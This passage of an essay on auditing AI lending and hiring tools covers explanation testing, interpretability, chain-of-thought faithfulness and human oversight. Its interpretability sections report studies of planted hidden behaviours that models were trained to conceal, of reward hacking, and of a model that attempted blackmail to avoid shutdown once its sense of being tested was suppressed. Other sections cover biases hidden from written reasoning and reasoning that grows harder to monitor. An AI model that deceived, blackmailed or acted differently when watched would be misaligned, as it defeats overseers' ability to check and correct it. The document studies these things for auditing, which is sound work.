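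2. She draws 300 refusals at random from the log, reruns them on the version that made the decisions and regenerates the explanations. Each should match the letter that the bank sent.
3. She repeats the explanations with different random seeds. If the main reason changes, the bank is using too few samples.
4. She submits every counterfactual to the model. For other explanations, she changes the features that the letter names and some that it leaves out, using a test that doesn't share the method's logic.
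5. She runs a second program that calculates the same quantity, and investigates any large difference.
6. For each explanation, the bank states the region in which it holds. She submits realistic applications from that region and reports the worst failures as well as the average.

If all 300 letters pass the first five steps, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's refusal letters from that model version and period would fail the same checks. This would show that the stated reasons affected the scores as the bank claimed. If Marta's letter also passes the sixth step, she can plan her repayments around it until the bank changes its model. The auditor would still not know how the model scores people outside the regions she tested, or whether the bank may lawfully refuse someone for being €500 in arrears.

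## Looking inside neural networks and language models

Marta's bank uses two facts about her, so an auditor can vary each one and compare the scores with the letter. A hiring or lending tool built on a language model reads whole documents, and nobody has drawn up a list of the features it uses. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the seven language models tested approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Tone isn't a field on a loan form, so an auditor who varied the form one field at a time would not test it.

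A language model can also write reasons for its own decisions. If the employer asks it why it rejected an applicant, it will produce a fluent paragraph about, say, a lack of recent experience. But that paragraph is another output of the model, and may not describe how the model arrived at the rejection. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its output. It could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

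### Tracing a calculation

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, the model represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept and work out which patterns feed into which others. They then change a pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

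Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. To read the activations, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activation *h* at layer *ℓ* affects the activation at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

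*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*)

They then multiply an activation by *J*(*ℓ*) and convert the result into word scores, using the matrix the model uses to choose its output. The highest-scoring words are those that this activation would usually make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

For the sum, the lens gave 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers traced the connections backwards and found that 42 received input from 21 and from a concept that the lens labelled "doubled". At this point they had only a hypothesis, because one pattern can follow another without being caused by it. To test it, they swapped individual concepts inside the model and left the question unchanged:

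| Swap inside the model | Answer it should produce | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 × 2 + 7 = 49 | 49 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 |
| "Doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 |

Inserting 63 produced 70 in one place and 133 in another, so the model was calculating with the number rather than just repeating it. This is good evidence about how the model multiplied, but the evidence about the first addition is much weaker. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, and that step seems to happen in a part of the activations that the lens can't read. Most of the influence on the answer came through parts that the lens could not name. The researchers also knew which intermediate results to expect, whereas an auditor investigating a rejected CV would not.

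### Whether a college stands in for race

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a similar intervention in hiring. They told language models not to discriminate and had them screen CVs that signalled different races and sexes. In simple tests, the models treated the groups almost equally. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black and female applicants, but discrimination law protects white and male applicants too. Because such details can change the results, an auditor should test a tool with the exact instructions that the employer gives it.

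Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of several models whose parameters are public. They averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference between the averages, after some rescaling, as a direction *u* that represents sex. They did the same for race. Whenever the model processed a CV, they moved its activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

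*v*′ = *v* + (*b* − *v*·*u*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the direction. If texts about men average 6 and texts about women average 2, the method sets every CV's position to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Where there had been no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

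One of their experiments helps to show whether a neutral detail is standing in for a protected characteristic, which outcome tests could not do. The researchers added a college alumni network to anonymised CVs, naming either a historically Black college or a mostly white college of broadly similar standing in the same city. The models treated the two groups differently, which might have reflected race, prestige or something else about the colleges. Editing out the race direction significantly reduced the difference. The researchers had derived that direction from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the result suggests that the models were using the college as a sign of race.

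An auditor could use this as supporting evidence, although a direction that represents race may also represent other things that correlate with race in the model's training texts. She should repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same size. If the gap shrinks just as much, the edit probably works by disrupting the model in general.

### Searching for unknown flaws

Karvonen and Marks knew which characteristics to look for. To test whether internal methods can uncover a flaw that nobody has described, researchers plant flaws in models and see whether an investigator can find them.

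Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations, and was further trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator, itself a language model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, a black-box method in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

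The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When models had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When models had learned it from examples of the behaviour, the rate stayed around 34%. A hiring tool trained on recruiters' past decisions also learns from examples, so the second result is probably the better guide to what an auditor can expect. One internal tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

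Gurnee and colleagues had more encouraging results with two models that had planted flaws. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked near the top of the lens's list, but they were almost absent in a comparison model without the flaw. The other model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the automated scoring used to train it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in those of its comparison model.

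In both experiments, the researchers knew the flaw when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice "bias" in a list of 25 mostly unremarkable words. The researchers also gave the lens to an automated investigator, which used it to assess 18 claims about six conversations. It did nearly as well as an investigator with a more expensive tool that describes activations in sentences. However, the researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier work with that second tool, so the test mostly measured whether the two tools agree.

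They describe the lens as useful for screening but say they are not comfortable claiming it is sufficient for monitoring. One reason is that well-practised behaviour may bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads. A routine preference learned from thousands of past hiring decisions could be that kind of behaviour.

Planted flaws may also be easier to detect than those that models develop by themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied behaviour that arose naturally in *Would this change your answer?* They showed a language model a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the user's message would change how another model, the target, behaved. They then let it use one of three tools that describe activations, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for different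 target models and for predicting models from three companies.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not whether one caused the other. The tool that describes activations in sentences produced an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor was not allowed to alter the model or the message, because it could then have come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore counts against reading activations as a way of identifying causes, but not against interventions like the one that tested the college names.

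It also suggests that an auditor should start with the text given to the model. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts. This established a cause without access to the model's interior, and a complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. Repeated attempts are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same text, so a single rerun of a rejected CV might change the outcome by chance.

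### Models that react to being tested

Internal methods may be more useful to auditors for checking whether a test was realistic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it worked as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its activations, and in 71% of runs its written reasoning stated that the scenario was a test.

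The researchers then removed the directions for about 27 words of this kind. Explicit statements that the scenario was a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. It still declined in the great majority of runs, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on signs that the scenario was artificial. But the original result of zero attempts had made the model look safer than it was.

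An auditor who submits invented CVs could face the same difficulty, even if the provider does not intend to cheat. A tool might follow the rules more closely when the CVs look like part of a bias test. None of these studies showed this in a hiring tool. An auditor with the necessary access could test for this by removing the same kind of direction and checking whether the selection rates change. Without that access, she can compare her results with the tool's decisions on real applications.

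### Circuits as technical documentation

The technical file required by the AI Act must describe a system's general logic. For a neural network, a provider might try to do this by describing a circuit, a subset of the network's internal connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would file the same description.

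The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The software counts 32,491 connections in the model and estimates which of them matter. The analyst has to decide how to estimate their importance, what to replace a connection with when switching it off, how to measure whether the remaining circuit still works, and how large the circuit should be. Mahale identified seven such choices, took the options for each from published software, and registered the plan before running the main experiment. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement for the technical file, such as one attributing the behaviour to a widely distributed mechanism in the early layers.

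The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings. One method crashed every time, which left 15,840, and in 8,279 of those no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 each produced a statement. If *n* combinations give a particular statement and *N* is the total, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

For example, if six of ten analysts wrote "early layers" and four wrote "late layers", *F* would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. In Mahale's experiment, *F* was 73.2%. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible settings lead to it, with a threshold of 80% in the most lenient version of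 the rule.

Making every analyst use the same settings would be of limited help. The most influential choice was how to measure whether a circuit works, and when Mahale held it constant, 59.4% of pairs still differed. Removing the circuit's size from the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the figure to 27.1%. That average includes circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all produced the same statement. The largest circuits had 10,000 connections, almost a third of the model, so they explain very little.

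Random circuits disagreed in 38.2% of pairs in the same comparison, so the real circuits contained some information about the model. But the real circuits did not seem to be different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections, and two circuits succeeded on the same sentences hardly more often than expected by chance.

This single-author preprint covers one small, old model and one task. A replication on a second small model was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared in August 2026, and nobody knows whether the figures would be higher or lower for a current language model. The experiment gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real auditors would probably follow similar guides, so 73.2% is not the chance that two of them would disagree. One of the four measures of success almost always produced a circuit and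 the other three usually did not, so that one measure accounts for about half of the statements.

The study is also limited by the kind of statements it examines. A regulator has less use for knowing whether a behaviour sits in the early or late layers than for knowing whether the tool lowers an applicant's score after a career break. Analysts might agree much more often on the second question. Even so, the study gives regulators a good reason to make providers declare their settings in advance, as with post-hoc explanations, and report how many reasonable alternative settings lead to the same statement.

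### Reasons the model writes itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An employer can log this text, which looks like a decision-maker's notes. Karvonen and Marks found that the chain of thought did not help detect the bias in their hiring experiments, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for their decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions with an automatic procedure:

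1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might influence the decision, such as the applicant's religion or command of English.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test establishes whether the factor shifts its decisions.
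4. Another language model checks the written reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. The factor counts as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of these cases.

In all seven models, at least one unmentioned factor affected decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion than for those with a majority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanation for rejecting one was the ratio of debt to income, and its explanation for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed mentioned religion.

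To test their procedure, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 secret biases. It can miss a bias if nobody suggests the relevant factor, and the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended way. It also has a legally important gap, because a model that dismisses a factor as irrelevant still counts as having mentioned it. The procedure could therefore leave out a case where a model falsely wrote that religion played no part in its decision, even though that is worse than not mentioning religion at all.

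The reasoning is more useful when it contains something incriminating. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often included comments on applicants' likely ethnicity, and in admissions it sometimes included diversity as an argument in their favour. If a hiring tool's reasoning included a comment that an applicant might soon have another child, an auditor would know what to test next. She would still need to run the test, since the model might have made the same decision without that comment. She can conclude very little from reasoning that contains no such comment.

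She may learn even less from it in future. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack. OpenAI means that the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

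OpenAI's tests concerned misbehaviour in general, so the results may not carry over to lending or hiring. But they show that this kind of evidence can get worse from one model to the next. A bank that replaces the language model behind its lending tool can't assume that the new logs will be as revealing as the old ones, even if the reasoning is equally long and fluent.

### What an authority could use today

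Suppose paired CVs have shown that the haulage company's tool deducts four points for a career break, and the authority wants to know whether the tool treats the break as a sign that the applicant is a woman. An auditor with access to the parameters could remove the direction for sex and submit the same pairs again. If the penalty disappears, but removing random directions does not affect it, the authority has a reasonable argument that sex was part of the cause. If the penalty remains, the tool may be penalising career breaks as such, and the case would depend on whether the employer can justify that. Either way, the paired CVs would still be the main evidence, because they establish the penalty without relying on anyone's interpretation of an activation.

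The same auditor could also search the activations for leads, or check whether signs of being tested affect the results. These uses are realistic because a mistaken reading would waste some of her time but not decide the case. They all require access to the model's parameters, which may be hard to get if the vendor rents its language model.

Evidence from inside a model can't yet support a letter rejecting a job applicant. An applicant is entitled to the reasons for her own rejection, and a list of words found in the model's activations doesn't establish those reasons. The employer would do better to edit the relevant facts in her CV, run each version through the model many times and tell her which changes altered the result. An authority should not accept the model's explanation of its decision unless the employer has tested that explanation in the same way.

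A provider cannot use these methods to prove that its system does not discriminate. Even the most successful tool in AuditBench failed to find the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, with ten guesses in each run, so failing to find discrimination is weak evidence that there is none.

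## Whether explanations help the people who oversee decisions

A lender that can't prove its system is free of error or discrimination can still have an employee review the decisions, and EU law partly relies on such review. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or decide not to use the system. Article 22 of the GDPR also lets some applicants demand that a person intervene.

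An explanation could help this employee. If she reads that the model refused an applicant because of a low income, she can check the income it used against the applicant's payslip. But a convincing explanation could also lead her to accept a refusal she would otherwise have questioned.

Article 14 partly anticipates this problem. It requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises this recognition of human fallibility as vague. A reviewer can be aware of the bias without resisting it, and a provider might claim to comply by displaying a warning that changes nobody's decisions. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, cite an argument that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines how to make oversight effective or competent.

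### A reviewer who adds errors

To check whether oversight is effective, an auditor needs a testable claim, for example that reviewers overrule wrong outputs more often than right ones.

Suppose a lending tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overrules 30 of the 100 wrong decisions (30%) and 60 of the 900 right ones (6.7%), so she has some ability to tell them apart. But she corrects 30 errors and makes 60 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 130.

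Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs she overrules and *f* the share of right outputs she overrules. For yes-or-no decisions, she reduces the number of errors only if

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

When 10% of the tool's outputs are wrong, the reviewer improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. She is only 4.5 times as likely. A better tool makes it harder for her to improve the results, because when only 2% of outputs are wrong, the ratio has to be more than 49.

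The override rate alone would not reveal any of this. Each reviewer in this table overrules 90 of the 1,000 outputs:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overruled | Right outputs overruled | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks cases at random | 9 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 172 |
| The reviewer above | 30 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 130 |
| A very good reviewer | 80 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 30 |

### What explanations change

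An explanation can affect the accuracy of the final decision, how often people follow wrong outputs, and how confident they feel. Experiments suggest that these do not change together.

According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules, similar to SHAP values or anchors, often did not improve decisions beyond what people achieved with the AI's prediction alone. The 2026 experiment tested prose explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. These explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

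This seems to be because the explanations persuaded people whether the prediction was right or wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With an explanation, participants followed predictions more often overall, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people at three stages of a difficult task. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. The published test statistics imply only about 27 participants. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, they would have done much better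 by copying every answer, so their main problem was trusting the AI too little.

The most favourable recent result comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which measured "appropriate reliance", meaning people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Written explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval allows for a rate of roughly 32% to 44% with explanations. The gain must therefore have come from people accepting more of the right advice.

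In the lending example, if explanations persuaded the reviewer not to make 30 of her 60 mistaken overrides, total errors would fall from 130 to 100. However, the lender could get the same result by not having a reviewer.

### Evidence instead of argument

Some kinds of help seem to do more harm than others when the AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unassisted raters with raters who saw different combinations of the AI's judgment, its confidence, its reasoning and the underlying evidence. On items the AI got wrong, raters who saw its judgment together with reasoning and evidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters, with about half the odds of giving the right label. At that rate, someone who would be right 60% of the time alone would be right about 41% of the time.

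Raters who saw only the judgment, or no judgment, did not do significantly worse. Those forms of help may still do harm, because all the estimated effects were negative, and one was almost as large as the statistically significant effect of showing a judgment with a confidence score. The harm from adding reasoning is much clearer.

Reviewers may also prefer the evidence to explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly called the underlying evidence the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who relied less tended to use the evidence. These are self-reports, and people who already trusted the AI may have seen no reason to read further.

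This suggests that a lender should show the reviewer the payslip and the payment record before the model's reasons. That would have helped with SmartLoan's refusal, where the explanation described the model accurately but the income figure was wrong. A fluent paragraph about insufficient income would have given the reviewer another reason to confirm the mistake.

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that the AI was unreliable when it was wrong. It also reports that people are more likely to question a decision if its visual and written explanations conflict. But in The Parliament Magazine, researchers wrote that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.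 An experienced loan officer may behave differently from the participants in any of these studies. Still, because the results are mixed, a provider shouldn't be able to satisfy Article 14 just by adding explanations to the screen.

### Reviewers with biases of their own

The best evidence on professionals concerns discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

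The Commission's two accounts of this study emphasise different findings. The European Commission (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, while the European Commission (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow discriminatory advice as fair advice. Both can be true if the professionals rarely followed either kind of advice, and at the same rate. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, and the remaining bias probably came from the professionals themselves.

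A reviewer can therefore fail to remove a tool's bias and also add her own. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although reviewers are probably subject to others. A provider that followed Article 14 exactly might warn its customers' staff about trusting the tool too much but not about their own prejudices about applicants.

It would also be unreasonable to expect an unbiased reviewer to detect most discrimination. A reviewer who reads one CV and one score at a time has nothing to compare them with, so she couldn't see the haulage company's four-point deduction for career breaks.

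### Doubts among financial regulators

Several financial regulators warned in 2026 that having a person check individual outputs, often called a "human in the loop", is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They said that firms must make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use generative AI. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of AI agents "is unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

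Banks and insurers had made similar comments to the Bank of England, whose *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, so their view deserves some caution.

Breeden was discussing software that trades or makes payments on its own, where a person may have no time to approve each step. A loan application can usually wait an hour for someone to review it, and other regulators still want people involved in credit decisions. Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority said that people should check AI credit assessments at numerous points in the process, not only at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

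On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued new guidance for bank examiners. The guidance puts instant credit decisions in the highest of four risk levels and warns that a person who just clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). It tells examiners to consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, but it creates no new requirements for banks, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

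Making an executive responsible for the whole process seems a good idea, but it cannot always replace review of individual cases. An applicant who uses her GDPR right to human intervention is asking someone to look at her own application.

### Giving the reviewer a better chance

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that many reviewers fail because their employers give them poor working conditions. A reviewer who has four seconds per case and has to justify every override to her manager will mostly confirm the system's output. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, adds in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that reviewers need an incentive to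 intervene. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight and assigning monitoring to people who did not help design the system.

These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on regulators' judgement, not experiments. There is some evidence that experts can oversee algorithms effectively. The article in The Parliament Magazine is mostly critical of human oversight, but it reports that child-welfare professionals corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice. Such professionals may have information about a family that the algorithm lacks, which is probably a better basis for overruling it than an explanation of its score.

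The argument for choosing carefully which cases to review is stronger, because it rests partly on arithmetic. The reviewer who overruled 30% of wrong outputs and 6.7% of right ones added more errors than she corrected because she reviewed every output, and 90% of them were right. If she reviewed only refusals that applicants had contested, and half of those were wrong, she would reduce errors as long as she overruled wrong refusals more often than right ones. Her rates of 30% and 6.7% easily meet that condition.

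The cost of each kind of mistake also matters. At the same rates, the reviewer would approve 210 of the 700 good borrowers and 20 of the 300 defaulters whom SmartLoan's model refused, reducing the number of errors by 190. But SmartLoan earns €400 on each good loan and loses €3,600 on each default, so it would gain €84,000 and lose €72,000, a net gain of only €12,000.

This assumes that the reviewer can tell the two groups apart as well as before, which may be optimistic. An applicant with a 12% risk of default will probably repay, but the file may not show that the refusal was a mistake. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The tool is likely to make more mistakes in those cases, so the reviewer has more to correct, but the cases may be harder for her too. A lender should test whether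 her review improves these decisions before relying on it.

### What an auditor should ask for

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests for Article 14 will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a detailed example of a checklist, with questions about which design choices reduce automation bias, how reviewers learn to interpret explanations, and whether they can correct rankings outside a few predefined exceptions. An auditor should ask these questions because reviewers can't correct errors if the system doesn't let them override it. But a company could answer them all well and still have a reviewer who makes its decisions less accurate, like the one who raised errors from 100 to 130.

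Three kinds of records would tell the auditor more:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates, by reviewer and applicant group | Reviewers who approve everything, or who treat groups differently | Whether the overrides were right |
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a long review was a careful one |
| Results on planted errors | How many wrong outputs reviewers catch | Whether they would notice other kinds of error |

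The FSB recommends tracking overrides and, for AI agents, investigating staff who consistently approve recommendations without changes. An override rate near zero, like SmartLoan's four-second review, supports the argument that a decision was in substance automated, although an excellent tool would also be overridden rarely. An auditor can look for the reviewers' own bias by comparing the tool's outputs with the final decisions. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and reviewers then advance five of the rejected men and none of the rejected women, the impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

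Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. The auditor takes real applications, changes some inputs or outputs so that the result is clearly wrong, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. The lender holds back the decisions on these cases so that no applicant is harmed. The planted cases should be rare, since reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become more alert than usual. The auditor also needs cases where she knows the output is right, or she will count the errors that reviewers correct but miss the correct outputs that they wrongly overturn.

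If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is roughly 22% to 40%. An auditor can also use planted errors to test whether explanations help at a particular lender. She shows explanations to a random half of the reviewers and compares the catch rates of the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 45%, she would need about 160 planted errors in each half, or more if a few reviewers handle most of the cases. That is a lot of work for a small lender, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* points out that such tests require considerable expertise in user studies. A large bank that reviews thousands of applications a month could collect the data in a few weeks.

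## What regulators can do when a system cannot be explained

If nobody can explain a lender's model and its reviewers miss most planted errors, a regulator still has options. She can require a model that people can read, make the lender prove that it complies, enforce rules that depend only on how the lender uses the model, or ban the use altogether. Each option has drawbacks, some of them for applicants as well as companies.

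### Models that people can read

Suppose SmartLoan replaced its model with a points table and approved anyone who scored at least 60. The figures are invented.

| Fact | Points available | The applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under €2,000: 0; €2,000 to €2,799: 10; €2,800 or more: 20 | €2,400 | 10 |
| Monthly debt payments | Over €800: 0; €400 to €800: 10; under €400: 25 | €600 | 10 |
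| Missed payments in two years | Two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 35 | One | 15 |
| Years with current employer | Under one: 0; one to four: 10; five or more: 20 | Six | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **55** |

SmartLoan had recorded the applicant's income as €2,400 instead of €2,900. With this table, she can work out for herself that the correct income would have given her 65 points and the loan.

Lenders usually derive the points from a statistical model of the odds of repayment. If 60 points mean odds of 9 to 1, and every 20 points double the odds, then a score of *s* means odds of

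9 × 2^((*s* − 60)/20)

Her 55 points correspond to a default risk of 11.7%, and 65 points would correspond to 8.5%.

The table also supplies the reasons for a refusal letter. American scoring firms generally give at most four reasons, according to *Towards algorithm auditing*. She lost 20 points for the missed payment, 15 for her debts and 10 for the recorded income, so the letter would list them in that order. The order might change if SmartLoan compared her with the average applicant instead of the maximum score, so the lender has some choice in how it ranks the reasons even when the model is readable.

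A points table is a simple kind of additive model, in which the score is a sum of separate contributions:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

In a generalised additive model, a computer fits a curve for each feature, and anyone can read an applicant's score off *k* charts. But one feature can't change the effect of another. At Marta's bank, extra income helps people without arrears three times as much as it helps her. The closest additive model gives the four kinds of applicants scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, instead of the real 0.85, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25. Every score is off by 0.05, though all four decisions stay the same. Explainable boosting machines, a modern type of additive model, can add a chart for a pair of features, which would remove the error here.

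A rule list is shorter still, and the first rule that fits an applicant determines the outcome. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with two or more missed payments, then refuse anyone who earns under €2,000 and pays over €800 a month towards debts, and approve everyone else.

### Rudin's argument and the evidence on accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that society should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

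This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's formula. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true. However, Günther and colleagues proved that counterfactuals may reveal nothing about a complex model beyond the facts they state.

The argument also depends on simple models being about as accurate as complex ones, because a much less accurate model would refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same records almost equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, claims that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, even at recognising images.

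Older evidence on tabular data, such as credit records, mostly supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that leading scholars think black boxes are probably no more accurate than interpretable models on the data most lenders use.

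More recent comparisons suggest that the answer depends on the dataset and on what counts as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven datasets. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect model scores 1. The better of two familiar interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored less than 0.05 below the best black box on five datasets, and 0.10 and 0.19 below it on the other two.

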